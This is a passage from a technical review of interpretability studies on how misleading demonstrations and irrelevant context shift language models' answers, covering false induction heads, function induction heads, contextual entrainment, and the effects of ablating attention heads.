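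To test the third property, promoting the attended label, Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output separately and subtracted the logit increase for the correct label from the increase for the permuted one. The five heads averaged 6.5, while 100 sets of five random heads averaged −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.41. The five heads clearly write in the direction of the wrong label. However, the lens includes a normalisation step that rescales each output to a standard size, so a head with a weak output can get the same score as one with a strong output. The 6.5 therefore doesn't measure how much the heads add to the wrong label's logit in the running model.

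Halawi and colleagues offered two reasons why a gap remained after they removed the heads. They may have missed some of the components responsible, or zero ablation may itself have done harm. For the second reason, they suggested trying mean ablation instead.

### When a late change of answer is correct

Halawi and colleagues tested the objection that GPT-J may simply have learned a new meaning for each label, as it would if the labels were arbitrary. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" as the labels for film reviews. If GPT-J were only learning a relabelling, the logit lens should give the same curves for both pairs, but the curves differed. With wrong demonstrations, the early layers predicted the true label more often than chance only when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative". This early success therefore depends on what those words mean, and the demonstrations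 have to overcome that meaning.

The control is less informative about the later layers. Accuracy also declined there with A and B, and Halawi and colleagues count this as overthinking too. But the letter A has no true connection with favourable reviews. If every demonstration gives B to favourable reviews and A to unfavourable ones, a model that answers B for a favourable review has learned the task correctly, and its answer is wrong only when scored by the opposite mapping. Accuracy can therefore fall in the later layers even when the model follows its prompt correctly.

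Overthinking also occurs when the demonstrations are correct. In that setting, predictions from the critical layer beat the full model's on most datasets across all 11 models. Halawi and colleagues suggested that the training objective and the classification task may be poorly matched. The later layers of a language model prepare predictions for every kind of text, and some of that processing may not help it choose between a few labels.

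### Heads that apply a rule

Arithmetic provides further evidence that a late change of answer can be correct. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, followed by one to complete: 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?. The answer is 7 if the model follows the examples rather than ordinary arithmetic, which gives 6. All six models tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to add one and improved with more examples. Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

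In the main test, Ye and colleagues made sure the correct answer to the last sum never appeared as an answer in the examples, so a head that copies an earlier answer would always promote a wrong one. To succeed, the model has to find the relation between the ordinary sums and the given answers and apply it to a new sum.

They searched for the heads responsible in Gemma-2-9B using *path patching*, which works as follows.

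1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and on an off-by-one prompt (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=), and store what every head outputs.
2. In the off-by-one run, replace one head's output with its output from the ordinary run, and let the change reach only a chosen target, such as the final logits or the input of one later head.
3. Measure how far the preference for 7 over 6 moves back towards the ordinary answer.

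When Ye and colleagues patched the direct path from one head in layer 39, of 42, to the logits, this undid 27% of the difference between the two prompts. They worked backwards from such heads and found three groups. Eight previous-token heads act at the answers in the examples and attend to the equals sign just before, where the model had prepared the ordinary sum. Ye and colleagues think these heads record the discrepancy between that sum and the printed answer. Six *function induction heads* act at the last equals sign, attend to the answers in the examples and carry the "+1" from there to the last equals sign. Four heads in the last two layers then seem to combine the results. The first two groups have the same layout as the induction circuit.

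When the researchers replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with those from the ordinary prompt, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference. Zero ablation and mean ablation of the function induction heads gave the same result as the replacement, so this result does not depend on which of the three methods is used.

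Each head supplied only part of the rule. Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to a run in which the model only had to repeat a number x. One head raised the score of x + 1, another raised the scores of all digits greater than x, and others lowered the scores of x or x − 1. Together, six heads and three weaker ones produced a clean shift by one. Copying seems the wrong word for this, since a head that lowers the score of x − 1 is not repeating anything from the prompt.

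The heads that Ye and colleagues identified produce 78% of the logit shift toward the off-by-one answer, which on average is not quite enough to override the ordinary answer. The ordinary answer led by 7.17 logits on the ordinary prompt, and the shifted answer led by 1.26 on the off-by-one prompt. When Ye and colleagues let only the heads in their circuit respond to the off-by-one examples, the ordinary answer still led by 0.56.

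The same six heads also mattered for other tasks, including adding two, answering multiple-choice questions with every answer letter moved on by one, a Caesar cipher (which replaces each letter with one a fixed distance down the alphabet) and addition in base 8. In each case, disabling the heads lowered accuracy on the unusual version and raised it on the ordinary one. The rule they carry seems simple. In base 8, the model has to adjust the ordinary sum only when a digit carries over, and it did so correctly in only 16 or 17% of those cases.

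### Copying a label or applying a permutation

Ye and colleagues proposed that the false induction heads belong to the same family. In both experiments, they think, the model first does the familiar part of the task, classifying the story or adding the numbers. It then applies a change it has worked out from the examples, either a permutation of the labels or "+1". Their logit-lens results follow the pattern that Halawi and colleagues found. In Gemma-2, the predictions from ordinary and off-by-one prompts began to differ noticeably after layer 25, and the preference for the ordinary sum dropped sharply after layer 38. Scoring the answers by ordinary arithmetic would make this look like overthinking, although the model had solved the off-by-one problem correctly.

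For permuted labels, the two descriptions are compatible. To apply a permutation, a model has to identify which label goes with vegetables in this prompt from the labels that followed earlier vegetables. A head that copies the label of a same-class example is therefore applying the permutation. The GPT-J data fit both descriptions equally well, and would still do so if the heads had performed better in every test.

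We can test the accounts against each other when the needed answer appears nowhere in the examples, because copying must then fail while a general rule can still succeed. Off-by-one addition meets this condition, but most permuted labels cannot, because nobody can deduce from how sports and animals are labeled that vegetables should be called "sport". The shifted multiple-choice questions may not meet it either, since there are only four letters and after several examples the model may well have seen what happens to each of them.

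There are also reasons not to treat the two kinds of head as one yet. Halawi and colleagues removed heads from GPT-J, while Ye and colleagues searched for theirs in Gemma-2, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, so the link is an analogy between circuits in different models. Copying may also play some part in the arithmetic. Gemma-2 and Mistral were more accurate when the right answer appeared among the examples. Ye and colleagues took this as a sign that these models rely on ordinary copying, but wanted more rigorous analysis before drawing that conclusion. In Llama-2, the function induction heads are all in the last three layers and do not overlap with the function-vector heads that earlier work linked to learning a task from demonstrations, so several mechanisms can implement a rule.

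The arithmetic undermines the idea that such heads are a defect one could safely delete. Ye and colleagues warned that zeroing them to make a model more truthful could also damage useful abilities, such as handling the cipher. The small loss with correct labels in GPT-J is not very reassuring, because a model that already associates "positive" with praise can label reviews correctly without learning anything from the demonstrations.

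### One wrong example in newer models

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* is the closest to a replication on recent models. It covers two Qwen3 and two Llama-3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but uses a different task. In the main version, the model sees arithmetic problems with a hidden operator and must infer the operator and apply it to new numbers. One example uses a different operator from the rest. The model cannot do the task without the examples, so they don't conflict with any ordinary meaning.

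One bad example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, and the damage persisted when seven good examples surrounded it. In 81% of the cases where the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B had applied the bad example's operator. Simple copying does not explain this well, because the wrong answer need not appear anywhere in the prompt. If the bad example multiplies where the others add, and the question contains 4 and 3, the wrong answer is 12. The model has picked up a rule from one example out of eight and applied it to new numbers.

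As in GPT-J, the competing answers gained probability only in the late layers. The paper identifies late "susceptible heads", whose support for the correct operator over the wrong one drops most when the bad example is present. Removing five of them from Qwen3-0.6B raised accuracy by a relative 10.3%. In the three larger models, removing 5 to 10 such heads gave gains of 0.9 to 4.3%, but four of the nine gains were smaller than their stated uncertainty. Removing random heads lowered accuracy by up to 5%, so the choice of heads matters. Still, a few late heads seem to explain less of the problem in these models than in GPT-J.

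The paper also finds heads in early and middle layers that attend heavily to one position in the list of examples and whose output changes sharply when the example there is wrong. Removing eight of these heads improved Llama-3.2-3B by 11.1%, more than removing late heads did. In Qwen3-4B, it also reduced the late heads' shift towards the wrong operator. So the late heads partly pass on what earlier heads select, which may be one reason so much of the gap in GPT-J remained after every late head was removed.

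## Irrelevant words that reappear in the answer

Wrong labels can reasonably affect a model's answer, because they are part of examples that it is supposed to learn from, but an irrelevant sentence should have no effect. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that one such sentence can make a model answer a school maths problem incorrectly. One of the problems asks for Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. The answer is 24, and it doesn't change when the researchers add a sentence about how old Claire's father was twenty years ago.

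Shi and colleagues started from 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, generated 58,052 variants, each with one irrelevant sentence added, and tested 4,000 of them. The main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002. With chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt contains a worked solution and the model writes out its own steps, it solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the variants. It solved every tested variant for only 6% of the problems, but this is a strict measure because each problem had about 40 variants. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

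The drop from 95% probably overstates the harm. The researchers had selected problems that their methods already solved, while the same prompt gave correct answers to only 60.3% of an unselected set. Some of the selected problems were presumably near the limit of the model's ability, so any change of wording might have made the model fail them. But selection cannot explain why accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off the topic of the problem and only 63.1% when it was on the topic.

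Only some of the errors repeated anything from the added sentence. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence, which said that a neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months, led to wrong answers with two prompting methods. With one, the model wrote that the soap buyer needs a new bar every 10 months and answered $960. With the other, chain-of-thought prompting, it did not use the 10 but multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96.

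### How newer models handle irrelevant text

Newer models are much more stable on average, at least when the irrelevant text is meaningless. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, but its accuracy on individual questions changed more, in both directions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-5.4 lost only 2.1 points on average, but lost 26 points on the tenth of questions where its accuracy fell most. GPT-5.5 lost 10 points on its worst tenth, and Mistral-Large-3 lost 53 points on its worst tenth of a set of hard science questions. These figures allow for random variation between repeated attempts. The models had their reasoning turned off or set as low as possible.

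The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the changes in two models averaged zero, so the questions themselves were not especially easy to disrupt. When the made-up words hurt GPT-5.4 on this benchmark, the new mistake was a wrong calculation in 62% of the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues classified. A tendency to repeat the made-up words cannot directly explain these wrong calculations.

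Distractors that make sense harm performance more. *BanglaMATH* (2025), which tests models on school maths problems in Bangla, reports that the performance of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 dropped by about 20% when two irrelevant statements were added. *DAGGER* (2026), which uses another set of maths problems with distractors, reports losses of 14 to 20 points for models that reason at length and up to 41 points for ordinary models. Training on problems with strong distractors can help. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that models trained this way also did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

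The evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that it partly reduced the instability. But *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found that more computation while answering made results worse in noisy settings, where some models lost up to 80% of their performance. The type of noise may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues included misleading documents that resemble useful ones, and a model that reasons for longer has more chances to rely on such a document, while it can draw little from a string of made-up words.

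### Contextual entrainment

These benchmarks measure whether the final answer changes. To find out what happens to the scores behind it, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, gave models short factual questions with and without a piece of context in front. For a token v that appears in the context, they calculated

change in logit = logit(v | context and question) − logit(v | question alone).

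They found that this change was consistently positive, even when the context was unrelated to the question, and named the effect *contextual entrainment*. The term refers only to the change in the model's output and isn't a claim about human psychology.

The researchers used four kinds of context. Here is an example of each for the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", whose right answer is "orange".

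| Kind of context | Text placed before the question | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The questions covered 15 relations, such as a country's capital or a company's headquarters, and the random words came from a collection of American English texts. The five models, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The averages are for Llama-3.1-8B.

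| Kind of context | Change in distractor's logit | Distractor's probability, without and with context | Correct token's probability, without and with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | +4.1 | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | +4.9 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random | +4.0 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

The distractor's logit rose in all five models for all three kinds of context. Niu and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001, but these overstate the strength of the evidence because the prompts are not independent. Some relations contain only 24 facts, which the researchers combined into many more prompts. The consistency across models and relations is better evidence.

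Niu and colleagues report that a distractor's probability could increase 10 to 100 times, and their averages support this for irrelevant and random contexts. For related contexts the increase was only about four to seven times, because a word like "white" was already a plausible answer. The distractor's average probability was still no more than about 5% in any model. Adding 4 to a logit multiplies a token's odds against any unchanged rival by 55, but a word that starts with one chance in 10,000 is still very unlikely.

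When the distractor was a random word, most of the probability that the correct token lost went to words other than the distractor. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding one random word lowered the correct token's probability by about 5 percentage points and raised that word's probability by 0.3 points. In the other models, too, the random word gained less than a fifth of what the correct token lost. The context therefore also disturbed the model's answer in some way that the distractor's logit does not capture.

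Related contexts made the correct token more probable in every model, although they also promoted a wrong one. A sentence about another case can clarify what kind of answer is expected. Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" as completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of", but a preceding sentence about Russian in Russia moved "Spanish" to the top. "Irrelevant" therefore describes such a sentence poorly, even though the sentence doesn't contain the answer.

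Irrelevant statements raised the logits of words they contained more when the statements were false. Before a question about Greece, the researchers wrote either that Japan is in Asia or that Japan is in Africa. The false context raised the logit of "Africa" more than the true context raised that of "Asia", and "Africa" also ended with the higher logit. Meaning therefore affects the size of the increase, although meaningless contexts cause one too. Niu and colleagues see this as a sign that models are especially vulnerable to misinformation. The experiment supports a narrower point, because the question was not about the false statement. Even if a model treated the claim about Japan as true, it would have no reason to put Greece in Africa.

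### Why ordinary induction does not explain the effect

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. The mango question ends in "are", which also appears earlier in the question, just before "mangoes". With "Promotion" in front of the question, literal induction would therefore make "mangoes" more likely. It would not do the same for "Promotion", because no word comes before it.

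The results for related contexts are harder to interpret. The sentence about bananas contains "are white", and the question ends in "are", so an ordinary induction head would promote "white". Several other templates also share endings. The result for random words is therefore the best evidence that a word's earlier appearance can promote it without a repeated prefix.

The simpler copying heads that Elhage and colleagues found in a one-layer model could produce this effect. Such a head can raise the logit of "Promotion" without a match, as long as it gives the word a little attention. Several weak contributions could add up to the 4 logits that Niu and colleagues measured, though they did not test this explanation.

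They also argue that entrainment differs from induction because meaning affects entrainment, while literal copying is largely independent of meaning. This argument is weaker, since sensitivity to meaning is compatible with a looser form of induction in which heads match by category, as the false induction heads in GPT-J do. For example, a head could match "the capital of Nigeria" with "the capital of Germany" and promote whatever city followed the earlier phrase.

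The most direct way to check whether the heads responsible for entrainment are also induction heads would be to calculate their prefix-matching scores, which Niu and colleagues did not do. Their appendices compare the heads found in repeated searches and test the heads found for one relation on the others, but do not compare any of them with induction heads. Entrainment as a behaviour does not require literal induction, but the two could still depend on many of the same heads.

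### Searching for a set of heads

Niu and colleagues looked for the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers). Testing heads one at a time could miss those that work together or compensate for one another, and there are too many combinations to test them all. The researchers therefore gave every head an on/off switch, called a mask, and used training to find a good setting for all the switches at once, while keeping the model's own weights fixed.

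1. Each head j gets an adjustable number lⱼ. The function σ(lⱼ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lⱼ)) turns it into the probability that the head stays on. A head with lⱼ = 0 is on half the time, and one with lⱼ = 2 is on 88% of the time.
2. At each step, the program draws a mask mⱼ for every head, either 1 (on) or 0 (off), and multiplies the head's output by it. It does this by calculating sⱼ = σ((lⱼ − log(log U₁ / log U₂))/τ), where U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1 and τ is a constant set to 1. The mask is 1 if sⱼ is above one half.
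3. The model processes a prompt with a distractor, and the program compares the logits of the correct token and the distractor.
4. The program adjusts every lⱼ to improve the result. A switch that jumps between 0 and 1 gives no indication of which way to adjust lⱼ, so for this step the program treats the mask as if it were the smooth quantity sⱼ. This technique is called a straight-through estimator.
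5. After 500 passes through the training prompts, the researchers choose the pass that gave the best combination of a large effect and few removed heads.

The quantity to improve has two parts:

J = [logit(correct) − logit(distractor)] + λ × (average of σ(lⱼ) over all heads), with λ = 1.

The first part rewards a larger lead for the correct token, and the second rewards leaving heads on. The paper presents this expression as a loss, which a program would normally minimise. But minimising it would favour the distractor and switch off as many heads as possible, the opposite of what the researchers describe. The signs make sense only if the program maximises the expression.

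The second part of J is an average over 1,024 heads, so the penalty for switching heads off is very small, about 0.001 logits for one head and 0.035 for 36. The rule for choosing the final pass was stricter. It added 0.1 for each head, apparently counting those left on, so switching off ten more heads had to widen the lead by more than one logit.

J does not account for how the model behaves without a distractor. The search looks for heads whose removal increases the correct token's lead as much as possible, even after the distractor's influence is gone. It can therefore select heads that promote wrong capitals in general or suppress the right one, as well as heads that help repeat words from the context.

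### Turning off 36 heads

For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, 3.5% of the total. Niu and colleagues set the outputs of these heads to zero and tested the model on prompts they had not used in the search. The table gives the averages with and without a distracting sentence about another country's capital.

| | All heads on, no distractor | All heads on, distractor | 36 heads off, no distractor | 36 heads off, distractor |
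|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token's logit | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Distractor's logit | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Lead of correct token | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Rank of correct token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rank of distractor | 1,756.7 | 37.5 | 1,707.3 | 1,289.6 |

In the intact model, mentioning another capital raised its logit by 4.24 and moved its average rank in the vocabulary from 1,757 to 37.5. With the 36 heads off, the same mention raised the logit by only 0.14, and the capital's average rank was 1,290. Turning off the heads eliminated about 97% of the contextual entrainment on these prompts, as measured by the logit.

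The other capital exerted a clear pull but did not override the answer. The correct token had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions. With the distractor present and every head on, its logit was still 7.69 higher than the distractor's, making it about 2,200 times as probable.

Copying a word from the prompt can override the correct answer. In an online summary of their paper, Niu and colleagues show a model that correctly completes "Greece is located on the continent of" on its own, but gives "Asia" as its most probable answer when the sentence "Japan is in Asia" comes first. Overrides may also be common in relations where the model is less sure of the answer. For the colour of a fruit's inside, the correct token led a distractor by an average of only 0.97 logits. The evidence that removing attention heads restores the right answer is thin, because the main results report logit leads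 and token ranks, and in the most detailed case the model's first choice was already correct.

The table also shows that the ablation did more than cancel the distractor. It raised the lead to 13.20, which is 2.44 logits above the original model's lead without a distractor (about 10.76). Turning off the heads widened the lead by 0.86 even when the prompt contained no distractor, mainly by lowering the scores of other capitals, so these heads must have been promoting wrong capitals that did not appear in the prompt. The other 1.58 logits came from the context, which raised the correct token's logit by 1.72 and the distractor's by only 0.14. This second part may not be a problem, because a sentence about another capital makes it clearer what kind of answer is needed, and the altered model could use that hint without also promoting the other city.

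In one example, Niu and colleagues told the model that the capital of Germany is Moscow and asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" ranked second and "Moscow" fourth among the possible answers. After the researchers turned off the 36 attention heads, the two cities fell to 53rd and 68th. Niu and colleagues count both as distractors, but "Berlin" appears nowhere in the prompt, so no head could have copied it. The model must have supplied it from what it knows about Germany. Since turning off the heads suppressed "Berlin" too, at least some of them seem to help propose capital cities more generally, whether or not the prompt mentions those cities.

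The choice of 36 heads is also uncertain. The researchers repeated the search five times for the same relation and got sets of 60 to 96 heads. For each pair of sets, they divided the number of heads in both by the number in at least one. The results ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for random sets. The searches clearly found some of the same heads, but for most pairs, at least half of the heads found were in only one set. Niu and colleagues suggested that the sets differ because other heads can take over when some are missing. The very small penalty on extra heads may be another reason, since a search could keep heads that contribute little.

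The test prompts were also close to the training prompts. The data contain only 24 countries with their capitals, and each prompt combines two of them, so the test must either use very few countries or reuse countries from the search. Because these distractors were all capitals, the result doesn't show that the same heads are responsible when the model repeats a random word like "Promotion".

Niu and colleagues found different sets of heads for different relations, with some overlap in function. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) investigates how much the relations share. Model size may also matter. The five models behaved similarly, but *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports opposing trends as models grow.

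### The cost to other tasks

Niu and colleagues report that removing the 36 heads had a small to negligible effect on the model's other abilities. On ten subjects from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, average accuracy fell from 56.3% to 55.5%. Changes in individual subjects ranged from a loss of 4.9 points in virology to a gain of 2.5 in US history. The model also had to correct misspelled words and translate English words into French, after one, two or five demonstrations. The right answer was among its three most probable tokens 0.6 to 3 points less often than before.

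The results for the other factual relations are harder to interpret. The paper relies on how often the right answer was among the top three or the top ten tokens. For the altered model, these two figures are identical in all 15 relations, while for the original model they differ in 13. Identical figures would mean that the altered model never ranked the right answer between fourth and tenth, which is unlikely. Its top-ten figures were probably also entered in the top-three column by mistake. If so, the apparent improvements in the top-three figures, such as a rise from 38% to 84% for the outside colour of fruits, are not real.

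Accuracy for the single most probable token gives a less comfortable picture for some relations.

| Relation | Right answer ranked first, original model | With 36 heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a landmark | 72.0% | 54.5% |
| Type of person suited to a task | 67.0% | 53.5% |
| City of a company's headquarters | 71.0% | 63.5% |
| Capital city of a country | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Language of a country | 37.0% | 60.3% |

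Niu and colleagues dismiss this measure as unstable because some questions have several good answers, as when an apple can be green or red. The objection is fair for fruit colours and suitable professions, but most landmarks are in only one country, so the 17.5-point loss on that relation needs explaining. Gains on other relations nearly offset the losses, so average accuracy over the 15 relations fell only from 56% to 55%. The heads are evidently not essential for recalling facts, but removing them changes the model's first choice more often than "small to negligible" suggests.

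None of these tests specifically measures the model's ability to repeat a new name from the prompt when that name is the right answer, which is the ability most obviously at risk. A model that answers questions from retrieved documents needs this ability constantly. In Niu and colleagues' prompts, the word from the context was always wrong, so nothing prevented the search from selecting heads that this ability depends on.

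### From a copied word to a wrong plan

Niu and colleagues suggest that contextual entrainment may be a major factor in distraction generally, and cite the maths problems of Shi and colleagues as an example of distraction. Their experiments leave open whether entrainment explains the failures on those problems, because they examine only the next token after a short factual question, and a wrong answer in maths can come from a mistake several steps earlier.

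Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied the maths failures in Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote two versions of each problem, one with a distracting clause that seemed relevant but wasn't, and one with a neutral clause of the same length containing the same numbers. They then selected 346 pairs in which the model solved the neutral version but failed the distracting one. Both versions contained the irrelevant numbers, so their presence alone cannot explain these failures.

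To find where the failures arose, Qu and Gomes ran the distracting version but replaced the model's internal representation of the problem with the one from the neutral version. Doing this at any layer up to the 22nd of 80 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it restored only 10% of it. According to their other experiments, between these layers the model decides which operations to perform, such as whether to subtract one quantity from another. It fills in the numbers around layer 40. The distractor therefore seems to make the model plan the wrong calculation rather than insert a wrong number into a correct plan.

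Qu and Gomes next searched layers 23 to 36 for heads that attend to the distracting clause. They found 163 that raised the score of the token that opened the model's first sentence about the irrelevant number, and 134 that lowered it. Doubling the output of the 134 opposing heads corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads from other layers. But doubling the output of the 163 promoting heads also corrected 33%, which suggests that these heads do not simply cause the distraction, since strengthening them should then have made it worse.

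Both groups of heads are necessary for solving ordinary problems. When Qu and Gomes switched off both groups on problems that the model normally solves, accuracy fell to 2%, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 98%. In a sample of the resulting failures, 91% involved a wrong or missing operation. By contrast, removing the 36 heads in Niu and colleagues' study did not impair the model's recall of any capital. In the maths problems, the heads that process the distracting clause also help determine which calculation to perform, so deleting them is not a way to make the model ignore the clause.

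## How the pull of earlier words varies across relations, whole sentences and model sizes

Niu and colleagues found their 36 heads using questions about capital cities. Searches for other relations, such as a company's headquarters or the colour of a fruit, gave them sets of 30 to 110 heads, and they concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a task or relation. If so, switching off this kind of copying in general would require a separate search for every kind of question. Later researchers dispute that conclusion. They also find that the pull of earlier words changes with model size, but they disagree about whether it is stronger or weaker in larger models.

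### Heads found for one relation and tested on another

Finding different heads for different relations is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ, because even repeated searches on the capital-city questions mostly had less than half of their heads in common. Removing the heads found for one relation and testing the model on another is more informative. In an appendix, Niu and colleagues removed the 36 capital-city heads and found that the right answer's lead over the distractor increased in all 14 other relations. On average, the gain was about half of the gain from removing each relation's own heads. This proportion was 98% for a country's largest city and 24% for the tool used in a task. Some of the variation may come from the number of heads removed, since the search had selected up to 110 heads for the other relations.

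In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Jinghan Zheng and Jiajun Shi tested this kind of transfer systematically in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 19 narrow relations, or subtypes, in four families: association (tennis and racket), attribute (banana and yellow), part and whole (wheel and car), and taxonomy (sparrow and bird). Each prompt with a distractor began with a true statement about another subject, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is".

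Their measure starts from the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the distractor:

M = logit(correct) − logit(distractor).

The attack drop is the amount by which the distracting sentence reduces this margin:

D = M(without distractor) − M(with distractor).

Normalised recovery is the gain from removing a set of heads, as a fraction of that drop:

R = [M(with distractor, heads off) − M(with distractor, heads on)] / D.

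For example, in the capital-city results of Niu and colleagues, the average margin was 10.76 logits without a distractor and 7.69 with one, so D was 3.07. Turning off the 36 heads raised the margin with a distractor to 13.20, a gain of 5.51, so R was 5.51/3.07, or about 1.8. R is 0 if turning off the heads makes no difference and 1 if it restores the original margin.

Zheng and Shi calculated R only for cases in which the model favoured the right answer without the distractor and D was at least 0.5. Of 2,280 test cases, 1,722 met both conditions, and their average drop was 3.86 logits. Fewer than half of the cases in the attribute family met them. The results therefore describe prompts in which the distractor has a noticeable pull, and don't measure how often it changes the model's first choice.

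### A shared set of 80 heads

For each subtype, Zheng and Shi used a mask search much like the earlier one and kept the 80 highest-ranked heads, about 8% of the total. They also ran the search on each family and on a balanced mixture of all the subtypes. They call the heads from the mixed search the global set.

| 80 heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found by the mixed search (global set) | 1.46 |
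| Found on the tested subtype | 1.40 |
| Found on the subtype's family | 1.31 |
| Found on the family, leaving out all global heads | 0.96 |
| Rarely found by the subtype searches | 0.08 |
| Random | −0.09 |

A single set thus worked about as well as sets tailored to each subtype. However, the mixed search used prompts from every subtype, so this score does not show how the global set would perform on an unfamiliar relation. The transfer results are better evidence for that. Heads found on a subtype raised its margin by an average of 4.72 logits. Heads found on another subtype in the same family raised it by 3.16, and heads from a different family raised it by 2.80, nearly 60% of the gain from the subtype's own heads. The difference between same-family and different-family heads was small, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero.

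On average, a subtype's set of 80 heads also shared 33 with the global set, against about 6 expected by chance. In Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the family sets overlapped with the global set to a similar extent. The 19 subtype searches together found 75 of the 80 global heads at least once, but this is much weaker evidence, because 19 random selections of 80 heads from the 1,024 would have included about 63 of them.

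Zheng and Shi describe the result as a "mixed circuit", with a large shared component and smaller parts that depend on the family and subtype. The data support this better than a fully shared or fully separate circuit. Calling the shared component a core may suggest that the copying depends on it, but removing the family sets without any global heads still gave a recovery of 0.96. Apparently, enough other heads contribute that removing 80 of them can also cancel most of the drop. The effect grew unevenly with the number of heads removed, with recoveries of 0.21, 0.72 and 1.46 for the top 20, 40 and 80 global heads.

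A recovery above 1 means the margin ended up larger than it was without the distractor, as happened when Niu and colleagues removed their 36 heads. Zheng and Shi list a "clean harm" of −0.99 logits for the global set, which apparently means that removing it increased the margin by 0.99 even without a distractor. Subtracting this from the 4.90-logit gain with a distractor leaves 3.91, close to the average drop of 3.86. On this reading, removing the heads cancelled the distractor's effect almost exactly and also gave the right answer a general advantage over wrong answers of the same kind. Averaging the ratios inflates recovery further, because a gain of 1 logit counts as 2 when the drop was 0.5 but only as 0.25 when the drop was 4.

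A gentler intervention gave a lower figure. In 100 cases, Zheng and Shi ran the prompt without the distractor, stored the global heads' outputs at the final position, and inserted them into the run with the distractor. This recovered 60.4% of the lost margin, compared with 6.5% for rarely found heads, so the global heads carry some of the distractor's influence. The two interventions are not directly comparable, because zero ablation removed the heads' outputs at every position, while the replacement changed only the last.

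Removing the global set also did less harm to performance on ordinary questions. On those from other relations, the right answer was among the model's three most probable tokens 82.9% of the time before the removal and 84.1% after it. Removing the subtype sets lowered this to 78.5% on average. Removing the capital-city set lowered it to 72.2%, and accuracy on naming a star's constellation dropped from 86% to 42%. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model needs for answering ordinary questions, while a search on many relations favours heads whose removal helps across relations. Removing the global set did hurt performance on tasks that require learning an arbitrary mapping from examples. The right answer was among the ten most probable tokens 61.0% of the time, down from 66.9%, with the largest loss on made-up labels.

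The design leaves open whether these are simply induction heads. As in some of the prompts of Niu and colleagues, the same words come before both answers, so induction would promote "Tokyo". The shared component may partly be a mechanism for continuing repeated phrases, which would work for any relation. A search with random words as distractors would avoid this problem.

### Promoting a wrong word and weakening the right one

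In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of head. They started from the observation that an irrelevant sentence such as "Computers are useful" can lower the logit of "Berlin" as the capital of Germany. A copying head that raises the logit of "Computers" makes "Berlin" less probable because the two words compete for probability, but this does not explain why the logit of "Berlin" itself falls.

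They scored each head by multiplying its attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct contribution to the right answer's logit, and called the highest-scoring heads *intrusion heads*. They then split each head's output according to which part of the prompt it came from. The irrelevant text supplied most of the extra support for the distractor but had almost no direct effect on the right answer, which lost support because the heads contributed less from the question's own words.

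Part of this follows from how attention works. A head that gives 40% of its attention to a distracting sentence about computers has only 60% left for the question. Blocking the head's attention to that sentence removes the sentence's contribution and also strengthens the question's, because the remaining weights must still add up to 1 and are therefore multiplied by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

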